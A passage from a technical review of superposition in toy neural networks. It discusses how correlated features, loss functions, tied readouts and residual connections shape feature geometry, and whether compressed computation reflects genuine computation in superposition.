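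These arrangements exist because the tasks use them. An angle's sine and cosine make it easy to add numbers that wrap around, and subtracting two cities' coordinates gives the direction between them. A linear readout of the coordinates, fitted to some of the cities, located others with an R² of 0.98. The researchers also removed parts of the learned representations to test whether the networks relied on these values:

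| Part of the representation kept | Accuracy, city directions | Accuracy, addition |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97.9% | 100% |
| Only the value-coding directions | 93.2% | 94.0% |
| Everything except those directions | 22.4% | 3.1% |

Each number in the addition task lies at a point given by a sine and a cosine. These are two features, each with its own direction, so the circle involves no superposition. It looks much like the circle of months, which the researchers count as 12 overlapping features. They propose telling the two cases apart by checking whether the arrangement follows how features occur together in the data.

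That check is less decisive for language models. Months occur together in a seasonal pattern, and a model may also need to calculate which month comes five months after November. Either would explain a circle with the months in the same order. Removing the circle and testing the model's calendar arithmetic would show whether the model uses the circle, but not how the circle first arose.

### Whether two training runs agree

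Olah and colleagues found that two copies of the toy model trained on independent features differ in which features interfere. Correlation between features largely removes this difference. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect in a different kind of toy model. This network receives sparse pieces of evidence for n classes, passes them through m dimensions and is trained to identify the class with the most evidence. It is linear, its readout has its own weights, and it is trained with cross-entropy.

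They used three kinds of data. In one, the inputs were independent. In another, inputs from two classes were coupled and became active together. In what they call the global condition, the classes formed a ring and neighbours tended to be active together. For each condition they trained ten networks and listed the cosine of the angle between every two class directions. They then correlated these lists for all 45 pairs of networks, which gave these averages:

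| Data | n = 6, m = 2 | n = 30, m = 10 | n = 90, m = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Paired | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Global | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.80 |

Paired data made the partners perpendicular but did not fix the other angles, which is the first preference that Elhage and colleagues described. Global correlations fixed the order of the classes around the ring. The similarity for independent data is a little puzzling, because the classes are interchangeable and the runs were trained separately, so the average similarity should be near 0. Something else, perhaps shared training data, must have made the runs slightly alike.

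If two networks have the same pattern of interference, the same small changes to the input exploit it in both. An adversarial example made for one network fooled another 5% of the time with independent data, 33% with paired data and 98% with global correlations.

The finding that results differ between seeds therefore applies to independent, interchangeable features, not to superposition in general. If every feature has the same statistics, swapping two of them doesn't change the loss, so which ones overlap is random. When features are correlated, some swaps increase the loss.

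Stevinson and colleagues found similar agreement in image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. For networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the similarity between seeds ranged from 0.80 to 0.99. Each photograph has only one label, so the classes never occur together, and the researchers think the shared pattern comes from which classes look alike. When they started instead from a network already trained on millions of other images, it learned to classify the photographs almost perfectly. The classes became nearly interchangeable again once the network no longer confused them, so they were about equally spaced, in an order that varied from run to run.

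### What the word data still decide in advance

Regular polygons also depend on the features being interchangeable, since changing the frequency of a single feature distorted the pentagon. Words differ in how often they occur and in which other words they appear with, so there is little reason to expect 10,000 of them to form a regular shape. Antipodal pairs are more robust, since they appeared even in the ring of 12 correlated features once the layer was wide enough.

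In the word experiments, the experimenter no longer chooses whether the features are independent or how often each one occurs, two of the most influential choices. Most other choices remain. The target is still a copy of the input, the values are never negative, and the readout is tied. The researchers list untied networks as future work.

They also chose how much text goes into each block. When they enlarged the blocks, more words were active at once, but fewer principal components covered 95% of the variance, and a linear readout could reproduce more of the network's output. Blocks of 20 lines combine words from different sentences and even different topics, whereas a language model processes one token at a time. So the balance between constructive interference and filtering in the word network depends partly on a setting with no obvious counterpart in a language model.

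A comment on Mendel's post objects more generally that specifying all the correlations between features gives "the entire game away", because those correlations nearly determine the embeddings. The months support this, since their circle is visible in the raw data before training. But the Imperial researchers measured the correlations instead of inventing them, so the arrangement at least reflects English text. The network's contribution is to determine which correlations are kept at a given width and when opposite pairs replace them.

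The largest remaining assumption is that words are the features. The researchers defend this by noting that sparse autoencoders trained on language models often find directions for words such as "January". Karkada and colleagues' explanation suggests another description, in which the time of year is a hidden quantity that influences "January", "ski" and "beach". If the time of year is the feature, two value-coding coordinates are enough to describe the circle and don't need to overlap, whereas if the 12 month names are the features, the same circle consists of overlapping directions. The word network can't show which description is right, because the researchers gave it one input and one output for each word.

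## Are the ReLU readout and squared error doing the work?

The word experiments replaced the synthetic data but kept the ReLU, the squared error and the tied readout. Elhage and colleagues write that superposition "doesn't occur in linear models", and the algebra for independent features shows that a linear network gains nothing from overlapping directions. But that result assumes a loss that weights the squared error on every output equally. With a different loss, overlap can help even in a linear network.

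### A hundred features in two dimensions

Roe and Goldstein, in *Alternative Models of Superposition*, trained a tied network with n = 100, m = 2 and no ReLU. Each training example has one target feature, with a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Every other feature is active with probability 0.95 and then takes a value between 0 and 0.1, a tenth of the target's range. An average example therefore contains about 94 weak features besides the target. The loss counts only the error on the target, t:

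L = (xₜ − x′ₜ)²

The network can output anything for the other 99 features without raising this loss.

Roe and Goldstein tested the trained network by switching on one feature at a time and checking whether its own output was the largest. It was for 31 of the 100 features. When they trained without any non-target features, they could fairly easily get more than 50 to pass. A feature failed when a neighbouring direction was slightly longer than its own.

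Roe and Goldstein argue that the ReLU reduces the squared error from interference by setting negative outputs to zero, but doesn't help identify the active feature, because the largest output stays the same. They conclude that superposition needs a nonlinearity only under certain assumptions about the loss. They spent about 30 hours on the work and say they are not confident in the findings.

A short calculation supports their conclusion. Suppose exactly one feature is active, the network is linear with zero bias, and the loss multiplies the errors on inactive features by a number λ. The standard loss has λ = 1 and the target-only loss has λ = 0. Without overlap, the network stores m features and drops the rest, so its average loss is 1 − m/n of the loss from outputting zero everywhere. With overlap, it does best with directions of equal length whose squared projections onto any line add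 up to the same total. Mathematicians call such a set a tight frame, and regular polygons are examples. If each direction has squared length a, the average loss becomes

(1 − a)² + λa²(n/m − 1)

in the same units. With the best value of a, 100 features in two dimensions give:

| Weight λ on inactive features | Best loss with overlap | Best loss without overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
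| 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.98 |

The two losses are equal only at λ = 1. If errors on inactive features count even slightly less than errors on active ones, a linear network does better with overlapping directions.

### What the target-only loss ignores

For features to be in superposition, their directions must overlap and a decoder must still be able to recover them. The target-only loss doesn't reward recoverability. If only the target is active, the loss is zero whenever every direction has length 1, even if all 100 directions are identical.

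The weak features in Roe and Goldstein's data penalise overlap, but the penalty doesn't keep features distinguishable. The bias can cancel the average interference, and the remaining error depends only on the feature vectors' lengths and squared overlaps. Any tight frame whose vectors have the right length minimises this error. One such frame has 100 evenly spaced directions. Another has 50 identical directions along one axis and 50 along the other, so no decoder could tell the features in each group apart. Both have exactly the same loss, so the spread of directions in the trained network probably came from its random starting weights.

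This also means that the count of 31 correct features reflects how precisely training equalised the directions' lengths more than how many features fit into two dimensions. At the lowest loss, all the directions have equal length, and every feature with its own direction would pass the test. But evenly spaced directions are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a feature fails if a neighbour is just 0.2% longer.

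The test inputs were also much easier than the training data, because they contained no interference. With 100 evenly spaced directions, the weak features in a typical training example would turn the hidden vector by about 13 degrees, even with the target at its maximum value of 1. The target's output would then be the largest only about one time in nine.

Readers raised a related objection in the comments. One wrote that restricting the loss to the target "feels like cheating", because the claim about linear models concerns reconstruction loss, and features packed this closely would falsely activate their neighbours. Another reported that Apollo Research had tried almost the same loss and always found that ignoring inactive features made the task "unrealistically easy". This commenter thought a network must be able to store features and also read them with little interference.

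The size of the false activations supports this. If one feature has the value 1 and the 100 directions are evenly spaced with length 1, the squared errors on the other outputs add up to 49. A ReLU reduces the total to 24. A network that always outputs zero has an error of 1, so by the standard loss this arrangement is far worse than storing nothing, with or without a ReLU.

The commenter referred to a note by Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah considers defining linear representations to require that a linear function can retrieve a feature's intensity "up to some amount of noise", but is not confident that this requirement belongs in the definition. The objection is therefore strongest if the experiment is meant to model hidden layers whose features later layers must read separately. It doesn't refute the narrower claim that the loss determines whether a linear network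 benefits from overlap.

### Selection and cross-entropy

Roe and Goldstein anticipated part of this criticism, writing in their post that selecting one term of the loss can be seen as "a covert non-linearity" that filters out interference. In the comments, the author replied that real models might have an effective way to handle a lot of interference, but conceded that selecting the target is "the difference that makes this experiment work at all".

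The selection is more powerful than an ordinary nonlinearity because it uses information the network doesn't have. A ReLU has to suppress false outputs using only the hidden vector, while the target-only loss relies on the experimenter's knowledge of which feature is the target. That knowledge isn't available at test time, so Roe and Goldstein pick the largest output instead. This is a nonlinear operation, so the decoder that identifies 31 features is nonlinear even though their network is linear.

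They also defend the loss by comparing it with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, which depends only on the probability given to the correct class. If z₁, …, zₙ are the network's outputs, cross-entropy is

L = −log(exp(zₜ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ))

The comparison is only partly right, because every competing output appears in cross-entropy's softmax denominator. If all 100 outputs equal the target's value, the target-only loss is zero, but cross-entropy is log 100, or 4.6, the same as for random guessing. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, studied classifiers with far more classes than dimensions. They found that training maximises the smallest margin between a class and the rest, so competing classes strongly influence the arrangement.

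Cross-entropy is still a better example for Roe and Goldstein's general point than their own loss. It only requires the correct output to exceed the others, which need not be zero. With 100 evenly spaced directions in a plane, a linear network can give the correct class a probability of 0.9 if each direction has a squared length of about 1,500. The linear classifiers that Stevinson and colleagues trained with cross-entropy also had more classes than dimensions. A commenter on Roe and Goldstein's post made a similar comparison with modern Hopfield networks, a type of memory model. Their capacity grows exponentially with their dimension because they use a softmax, the same function that turns outputs into probabilities in cross-entropy.

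But cross-entropy assumes one correct answer per input. This suits the last layer of a language model, which predicts a single next token. A hidden layer may have to supply several features at once, each with its own value, and picking the largest output can't do that.

### How many features fit depends on the decoder

The same hidden layer can hold two recoverable features or none, depending on the decoder. In Shi and colleagues' example, two independent features, each on with probability p and otherwise off, share one dimension in opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂. A ReLU readout recovers each with an R² of 1 − p/(1 − p), which is 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01. A linear decoder's R² for each feature never exceeds 1/2, however rare the features are, because each contributes half of the variance in h. The best linear estimate of x₁ is p + h/2, so at p = 0.1 it gives −0.4 instead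 of 0 when only feature 2 is active.

Shi and colleagues call the number of recoverable features per dimension the packing degree. If features are rare and recovery requires an R² well above 1/2, the packing degree in this example is 2 with a ReLU decoder and 0 with a linear one.

The limit on linear decoders applies at any width. If the features are independent and have equal variance, their R² values under the best linear readout add up to at most m, the number of hidden dimensions. For 100 features in two dimensions, the average R² can't exceed 0.02. The total can exceed m when features are correlated, which makes linear superposition possible in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*.

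R² is an average over inputs. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, instead studied how wide a layer must be to guarantee recovery when up to k features are active at once. In their setting, a single linear map must read every feature with an error below ε, whichever features are active and whatever values between −1 and 1 they take.

A width proportional to k² log n, with a constant that depends on ε, is enough to keep the combined interference from k active features below ε. At that width, random directions overlap by less than ε/k, so the k overlaps add up to less than ε.

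The harder part of the proof shows that no linear map can do much better. The table of overlaps between readout directions and feature directions has rank at most m, and its diagonal entries must be close to 1. By a known theorem, such a table must have a large off-diagonal entry if m is too small. Garg and colleagues apply the theorem to many smaller tables within the full one to show that some readout direction would then overlap by more than ε/k with at least 2k other features. At least k of these overlaps would have the same sign, so activating those k features together would produce an error above ε. The width must therefore grow at least as fast as (k²/log k) × log(n/k).

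This guarantee covers the worst combination of features, which may hardly ever occur. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, asks how wide the layer must be for a given set of k active features if the directions are random. The interference terms then vary in sign and partly cancel, so their total grows like √k instead of k, and a width proportional to k log n is enough.

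The difference is large for a million features, an error limit of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%. With ten active features and no noise, the formula from Garg and colleagues' proof gives a sufficient width of about 25,800, and Vompa's gives about 1,530. With 20 active features, the widths are about 103,000 and 3,060. Vompa also ran 40,000 simulated trials for each combination of settings, with up to 24 active features. A Gaussian approximation predicted the failure rate closely when failures were rare.

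Sparse optimisation achieves a similar width and keeps the worst-case guarantee. One method, basis pursuit, finds the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that could have produced the hidden vector. It exactly recovers every input with up to k active features if the decoder has the feature directions and they are suitable, as random ones usually are.

| Decoder | What it guarantees | Width needed, up to constants |
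|---|---|---|
| One linear map | Small error on every input with k active features | Between (k²/log k) × log(n/k) and k² log n |
| Linear map, bias and ReLU | Correct on/off answers on every input with k active features | The same range |
| One linear map, random directions | Small error with high probability for a given set of active features | k log n is enough |
| Basis pursuit | Exact values on every input with k active features | k log(n/k) is enough |

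The second row may be surprising, since a ReLU raises R² from 1/2 to almost 1 in the one-dimensional example. Garg and colleagues prove that row's result for features that are either on or off. A ReLU output is positive exactly when the linear readout exceeds a threshold, so a ReLU can separate "on" from "off" only if the linear readout already does. In the one-dimensional example, a threshold of 0.5 on h is enough to detect feature 1 whenever at most one feature is active. The ReLU makes the recovered values more accurate by removing false outputs for absent features. When both features are active, h is zero, so every decoder fails.

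*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) makes the same distinction between recovering values and identifying active features. When n exceeds m, a linear readout can't reproduce every value exactly, but a threshold on it can identify the active features without error. Roe and Goldstein were therefore right that a ReLU doesn't help to find the largest output. The ReLU matters in the standard model because squared error penalises every non-zero output for an absent feature. Other losses can change the result too. Borobia and colleagues report that replacing squared error with fourth-power error has a large effect in networks that compute.

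The choice of activation function also affects how much superposition can reduce the loss. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner generalize their result about the cube to any odd power r. They prove that with very sparse features and n greater than mʳ, the largest possible reduction is proportional to pmʳ. This is because raising a linear readout to the power r is equivalent to reading linearly from the mʳ products of r hidden coordinates, so the activation function acts like extra width. When p is below about 1/m⁵, for example, a fifth power allows a larger reduction than a cube. For feature values with a Gaussian or similar distribution, the reduction also can't exceed a constant times m. The proof assumes only that the output depends on the hidden vector, so this limit applies to any decoder.

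In a language model, nobody specifies the decoder. A single later layer resembles a linear map followed by a nonlinearity, but Vompa points out that transformers can do sparse decoding in several steps. A model that did so could store features too densely for a standard sparse autoencoder to recover, because the autoencoder's encoder has only one step.

### What a tied readout costs

The standard model also restricts its decoder by reusing the encoder's weights, which makes the readout "tied". Shi and colleagues calculate the error of a linear readout for n independent features with equal variance V in m dimensions. If the feature directions have length 1 and form a tight frame, the total error is V(n − m) for the best untied readout and n/m times that for the tied one. For the pentagon, the tied readout has an error of 7.5V and an R² of −0.5 for each feature, which is worse than always guessing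 the mean. The best untied readout has an error of 3V and an R² of 0.4.

This comparison makes tying look worse than it is, because the best untied readout of a tight frame is the tied one multiplied by m/n. For the pentagon, it returns 0.4 of a feature's own value and shrinks the interference by the same factor. A tied network can produce the same output by shortening its directions to a squared length of m/n, which the standard model allows. The factor of n/m applies only when the directions must keep length 1.

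Shrinking the readout also doesn't make features easier to distinguish, because it leaves the ratio of interference to signal unchanged. Before comparing interference, Borobia and colleagues therefore rescale each readout so that a feature's own value comes through at full strength. After this rescaling, untying gives no advantage for a tight frame.

Tied weights aren't necessary for the main result either. *The Persian Rug* (2024) studies a ReLU network with separate encoder and decoder weights, trained on sparse data with squared error. As the hidden layer widens, this network's loss falls much faster than that of a linear network, which falls only in proportion to the added width.

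But tying does affect the geometry. In an untied network, the output depends only on VᵀW, where the columns of V are the readout directions. Stretching or skewing the hidden layer with any invertible linear map therefore leaves every output unchanged if the readout reverses the map. For example, doubling the first hidden coordinate of a pentagon changes the angles between neighbouring directions from 72 degrees to 57, 103, 40, 103 and 57 degrees. Halving that coordinate in the readout restores the original outputs, so the regular and distorted pentagons have the same loss. Their feature dimensionalities, which Elhage and colleagues calculate from the encoder alone, would still differ.

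Overlapping feature directions don't have to interfere if the readout is untied. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with two features, "cat" and "happy". If the encoder writes them along (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), a tied readout of "cat" picks up 0.6 of "happy", but a readout along (1, −0.75) returns "cat" exactly and ignores "happy". Interference stays small as long as each readout direction is nearly perpendicular to the *other* features' encoder directions. With enough dimensions, a feature's encoder and readout directions can be almost perpendicular to each other.

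Tying the weights also makes interference symmetric, because the entry of WᵀW that connects feature 1 to output 2 always equals the one that connects feature 2 to output 1. Olah and colleagues therefore had to untie the readout when they replaced copying with a random circuit, whose connections need not be symmetric.

Garg and colleagues prove that if the encoder and readout directions have lengths close to 1 and the readout error is small, each feature's two directions must nearly match, and the directions of different features must be nearly perpendicular. Limiting the lengths can therefore have some of the same effect as tying the weights. If an untied network learned a regular pentagon, the explanation would have to include something besides the reconstruction loss, such as weight decay.

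## Does superposition appear when the network must compute rather than copy?

Most of the networks described so far learn to copy their input, so their target is the list of features itself. A network that drops a feature makes an error on that feature's output, which means the task rewards keeping every feature. Other tasks can reward discarding features. If the target were only the sum x₁ + x₂, a network could store the sum along one direction, lose the two separate values and still make no error.

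Real networks also compute new quantities from their features. A network performs *computation in superposition* when it computes more nonlinear functions of sparse features than it has neurons. Evidence that networks can store features in superposition doesn't show that they can also compute in superposition, because computing can require a much larger network. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, cites Micah Adler and Nir Shavit's theoretical finding of an exponential gap between the number of features a layer can store and the number of computations a network of the same size can perform.

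### A hidden layer that avoids its own ReLU

Elhage and colleagues began with a small change to the copying network, adding a ReLU to the hidden layer:

h = ReLU(Wx)

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The neurons became polysemantic when features were sparse. But copying non-negative values doesn't require a hidden ReLU, and the network uses it only where necessary.

Suppose two features share one neuron in opposite directions. The neuron's value is ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is zero whenever feature 2 is active alone, so the network loses feature 2. A hidden bias of 1 changes the value to 1 + x₁ − x₂. This is never negative, so the ReLU has no effect, and the readout can subtract the 1 to recover the ordinary antipodal code. Elhage and colleagues found that networks with a hidden bias learned positive biases. Networks without one approximated it by averaging over many features, if they had enough. The team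 considered this a serious weakness of the model. The model's polysemantic neurons show how a ReLU restricts storage, but they are not evidence of computation in superposition.

### Absolute values

The next network had to use its hidden ReLU. Each feature takes values between −1 and 1, and the target is its absolute value. The readout has its own weights, followed by a bias and a ReLU. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the network needs two neurons for each feature if features don't share neurons. With three features and six neurons, the trained network used this solution.

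The team then trained networks with 100 features and 40 neurons, enough to handle 20 features without sharing neurons. When features were often active, each neuron represented a single feature. When features were sparse enough, the network represented more features than it had neurons. At intermediate sparsity, the most important features tended to have dedicated neurons, while many other neurons combined one main feature with several weaker ones.

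This is evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, but it doesn't show how much the network gains from it. Elhage and colleagues point out that changing the sparsity changes the task, so losses at different levels of sparsity aren't comparable. The importance weights also limit the possible gain. Each feature is 0.8 times as important as the one before, so the first 20 account for about 99% of the total importance. A network that handled only those 20 would remove almost all of the loss.

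Elhage and colleagues also worked out how one of these networks shares neurons, a pattern they called asymmetric superposition. For example, a neuron might read feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, then write to output A with weight ½ and to output B with weight 2.

| Active feature | Neuron | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = 1 | 2 | 1 (correct) | 4 (should be 0) |
| B = −1 | ½ | ¼ (should be 0) | 1 (correct) |

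If the input weights were 1 and −1 and the output weights were both 1, each feature would add a false 1 to the other's output. The unequal weights move most of this interference to output B, which receives a false 4 when A is positive. Another neuron then subtracts enough from output B to push it below zero, and the output ReLU removes it. The false ¼ that remains in output A has a squared error of only 1/16. The method needs the output ReLU, and it also relies on sparsity because the inhibition can suppress B's true value when both features are active.

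### Fifty neurons and a hundred ReLUs

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced a computing task with a clearer baseline. They were testing a method for splitting a network's weights into separate mechanisms, and needed a network that performs more computations than it has neurons. Their network has 100 features and 50 ReLU neurons. Each feature is active with probability 0.01, and active features take values between −1 and 1. The target is yᵢ = xᵢ + ReLU(xᵢ), and the loss is squared error.

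A fixed random matrix, W_E, maps the 100 features into 1,000 dimensions, and its transpose maps the result back to the outputs. The neurons read from the 1,000-dimensional vector and add their results to it, so the original vector also reaches the output. This direct path, called a residual connection, was meant to supply xᵢ, leaving the neurons to supply ReLU(xᵢ).

Without superposition, the 50 neurons could compute 50 of the ReLUs exactly and ignore the rest. An active feature is positive half the time, and its mean square is then 1/3, so ignoring it gives an average squared error of 1/6. Only half the features are ignored, which makes the average 1/12, or 0.083. (All the losses in this comparison are per feature and divided by p.)

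The trained network had a loss of about 0.06 and treated all the features nearly alike. When one feature had the value 1, its output was about 1.6 instead of the target of 2. This looked like 50 neurons approximately computing 100 functions.

Braun and colleagues suspected that the solution might not depend on sparsity as much as computation in superposition should, so they gave it a separate name, compressed computation. They also explained that they chose a width of 1,000 because the trained network beat the baseline there, while smaller widths caused more interference and worse performance.

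### What the residual connection added

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions are not exactly perpendicular, so the connection returns W_EᵀW_E x instead of x. The neurons have to make up the difference. Their real target is therefore

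y = ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − W_EᵀW_E

and I is the identity matrix. M mixes a little of every other feature into each target. A typical entry is only about 0.03 in size, but each target contains 99 of them.

This equation let the team replace the original architecture with a plain layer of 50 neurons and vary M directly. The network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs when M was zero, but it did when M was random, and a symmetric random M reproduced the original results almost exactly. The loss fell as the team increased the typical size of M's entries from zero to about 0.03, then rose as the entries grew larger.

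Training with mixing might still have led the network to a solution that also works without mixing. To test this, Bhagat and colleagues trained a network with mixing and then continued training it on the clean target, and the loss immediately returned to the baseline.

The weights also gave evidence of M's role, since the directions that the neurons read and wrote lay mostly in the space spanned by the eigenvectors with M's 50 largest eigenvalues. The team also constructed weights from M alone, without training, that beat the baseline but didn't match the trained network's loss. Shi and colleagues note that the published curves come from single runs without error bars, and that the full mechanism is unresolved. But the tests with M = 0 are direct, and they remove the original evidence for computation in superposition.

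### Why mixing helps and the clean task doesn't

The earlier limit on linear readouts, V(n − m) for n independent values with variance V, explains much of this result. It applies because each output of the 50-neuron layer is a weighted sum of neuron activities, with no ReLU afterwards. It holds however the network computes those activities. For the clean ReLU task at p = 0.01, the limit is only 0.4% below the baseline, so computation in superposition can barely reduce the squared error.

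Mixing lowers the limit by making the targets correlated. Since ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, the full target is (I/2 + M)x + |x|/2. Along a direction where M has eigenvalue λ, the target's variance is roughly proportional to (1/2 + λ)² + 1/4. The variance is therefore greater along directions with positive eigenvalues, and the best linear readout keeps the 50 directions with the most variance. For random directions in 1,000 dimensions, this lowers the limit from 0.083 to about 0.057, close to the trained network's 0.06. An accidental correlation between the targets can therefore account for nearly all of the improvement.

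The same limit helps reconcile this result with the absolute-value network, which shared neurons under squared error but had an output ReLU that could remove negative interference. Shi and colleagues contrast the compressed-computation result with copying models, where squared error also produces sharing, and recommend studying the task, architecture and loss together. The copying models have an output ReLU too, so the output layer may explain the contrast better than the difference between copying and computing does.

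The episode also affects the methods the model was built to test. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) applied a newer method to the same network and split its input weights into 100 parts, one for each feature. In the output weights it found a single part that used all 50 neurons, whereas Braun and colleagues had found 100 parts. A separate part for each feature doesn't show that the network computes 100 ReLUs, because a network that fits the mixing term also needs input weights for every feature.

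### Changing the exponent

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (July 2026) returned to the task without the residual connection. Heimersheim had also worked on both earlier studies. The target was now exactly ReLU(x), and the networks had 50 neurons for 100 features, with p = 0.02. The two researchers trained the networks to minimise the average of |error|^q, where q = 2 gives squared error and q = 4 gives what they call L⁴ loss.

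With squared error (q = 2), the network learned half the features and ignored the others. With q = 2.5, 3, 4, 6 or 8, it learned all 100 about equally well. The researchers calculated each feature's mean squared error on inputs where that feature was positive, then divided the standard deviation of these errors by their mean. This ratio, the coefficient of variation, is 1 when half the features have no error and the other half have equal errors. It was 0.999 for q = 2 and between 0.028 and 0.046 for the higher exponents. Across ten random seeds, it varied by at most 0.003.

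A network that always outputs zero also treats every feature alike, so an even spread of errors isn't enough to show superposition, and the size of the error matters too. A network that computed half the features exactly and ignored the rest had about 28 times the fourth-power error of the trained one. Adding a constant to its outputs for the ignored features reduced this only to 26 times. So the trained network must have been using its neurons for more than one feature.

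### The code that training found

The network assigned each feature a small set of neurons, which the researchers call its codeword. Most input weights were around −0.02, while a separate group clustered around 0.34. Each feature had five to seven of these large weights, and each neuron received them from 10 to 12 features. Since there are about 2.1 million ways to choose five neurons out of 50, 100 features can easily have different codewords with little overlap.

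When a feature is positive, the neurons in its codeword become active, and a linear readout combines their activities to recover the feature's value. This readout was almost proportional to the pseudoinverse of the input weights, the standard linear method for undoing a matrix as far as possible. Replacing the trained readout with a scaled pseudoinverse raised the loss by only 15%.

To test the role of the codewords, they took the activities that one feature produced on its own neurons and placed them on another feature's neurons. For every pair of features with codewords of equal length, the largest output then belonged to the second feature. The choice of neurons therefore identifies the feature, and their exact activities matter much less.

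The researchers also rebuilt the network from its codewords and three numbers: one value for every weight inside a codeword, another for every weight outside it, and a scale for the pseudoinverse readout. The rebuilt network had 1.13 times the trained network's loss. It needs a table of codewords as well as the three numbers, but the table doesn't have to be the one the network learned. Codewords that the researchers designed, with five neurons each and little overlap, gave 1.12 times the trained loss. Random codewords, also with five neurons each, gave 1.90 times.

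The large weights vary more than the three-number description allows. Neurons that serve more features tend to have smaller weights, but this accounts for only about two-thirds of the variation, and the rest is unexplained.

Errors were also spread evenly in networks of other sizes. Their coefficient of variation was 0.06 in a network with 1,000 features and 500 neurons, and 0.20 when the original 100 features were embedded in only 50 dimensions. The researchers did not check these networks for codewords, so the even errors are weaker evidence of the same mechanism.

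### How much the exponent decides

The researchers chose the fourth power because it penalises large errors more heavily, which they expected to favour networks that approximate every feature. One can therefore object that their choice built superposition into the experiment. A simple calculation shows how far this is true.

Suppose one feature is active with the value 1. A network that serves 50 features exactly makes no error half the time and an error of 1 the other half, so its average loss is 0.5 for any exponent. A network that shares neurons evenly returns a fraction α of the correct value and adds small false values to the other 99 outputs. With 50 hidden dimensions and a linear readout, the squares of these false values must add up to at least α² on average. If they are all equal in size, each is about 0.1α, and the loss is

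(1 − α)^q + 99 × (α/√99)^q

The best choice of α for each exponent gives:

| Exponent q | Loss from serving half the features | Loss from sharing | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.058 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.0056 | 0.82 |

The two solutions tie at q = 2, and sharing does better at every higher exponent. The fourth-power network that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained also returned about 0.81 of each feature's correct value, close to the 0.82 predicted here. The calculation overstates the total benefit, because about 60% of their inputs contain two or more active features and real codewords don't overlap equally.

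The tie at q = 2 also breaks when several features are active at once. If features with values 0.8 and −0.5 share a neuron with equal weights, the neuron responds to their sum, 0.3, instead of 0.8. A network with separate neurons avoids this error, so serving only half the features gives a lower squared error.

The loss thus largely determines whether the network shares neurons, which fits the large effect that Borobia and colleagues reported. But the calculation doesn't predict the codewords of five to seven neurons or the two distinct groups of weights. Those come from training and are the more informative part of the result.

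The calculation also shows that squared error, combined with a linear output, makes a substantial gain from superposition impossible on the clean task. We can therefore infer as little about networks in general from a negative result under these conditions as from a positive result under fourth-power error.

### Many small errors or a few large ones

One of the two solutions misses half the features completely, while the other recovers all of them approximately but also produces small nonzero values at many outputs that should be zero. Measuring a feature's error only on inputs where that feature is positive leaves out most of these false outputs, much as the target-only loss did.

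If every false output counts, the sharing network has the higher squared error. When one feature has the value 1, returning 0.81 of it gives a squared error of 0.036 on that feature, and the false values on the other outputs add at least 0.656 on average. The total is at least 0.69, compared with 0.5 for serving half the features exactly. The sharing network has the lower fourth-power error because the small false values become almost negligible when raised to the fourth power.

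This supports a more favourable reading of the experiment, in which the exponent shows when superposition is worth having. If a later layer can ignore a false value of 0.08, as a ReLU with a negative bias can, spreading small errors over many outputs is better than losing half the features. If the later layer adds up all the outputs, the small errors may matter more. The experiment has no later layer, so the exponent stands in for how the rest of the network would use the result.

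### How much computation is involved?

The ReLU task is also close to copying, because the experimenters chose a target function that matches the neurons' own activation function. For any positive weight w, ReLU(wx) = w × ReLU(x), so when one feature is active, the neurons in its codeword automatically compute the required function and hold a compressed copy of ReLU(x). The remaining problem is to read out 100 such values from 50 neurons, which is almost the same as the copying task.

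The target also has one output for every input feature, as in the absolute-value task. In both cases the network must still preserve information about every feature the experimenter listed. Newgas makes a related criticism of earlier toy models, calling their computation "largely trivial". Newgas studies networks that must compute the logical AND of every pair of inputs. With 100 inputs, that would be 4,950 functions, each combining two features.

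Tasks with AND functions also need careful controls. Shi and colleagues describe a proof by Kaarel Hänni and colleagues that suitable *random* one-layer networks already make every pairwise AND approximately readable. So being able to read an AND from a trained network's neurons doesn't show that the network learned to compute it, or that later layers use it. Hänni and colleagues had also proposed random sparse binary codes for such computations. The code that Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found in training resembles these, though their task uses continuous values and a single layer.

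### A similar code from a different loss

In a concurrent experiment, Gibson (2026, *Neural networks learn bloom filters*) obtained sparse binary codes without choosing an exponent. The network receives a weighted sum of vectors representing a few tokens from a large vocabulary. Whatever the weights, it must assign equal probability to those tokens and zero to all others. Gibson's network therefore has to identify which tokens are present, while Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's has to return each feature's value.

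Gibson trained the network with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The trained network closely resembled a Bloom filter, a data structure for testing whether an item belongs to a set. Each token has a small group of positions, called its hash. The hidden layer marks every position used by the tokens present, and the output favours tokens whose positions are all marked. The output can therefore favour an absent token if the other tokens cover all its positions. An ideal Bloom filter never misses a token that is present.

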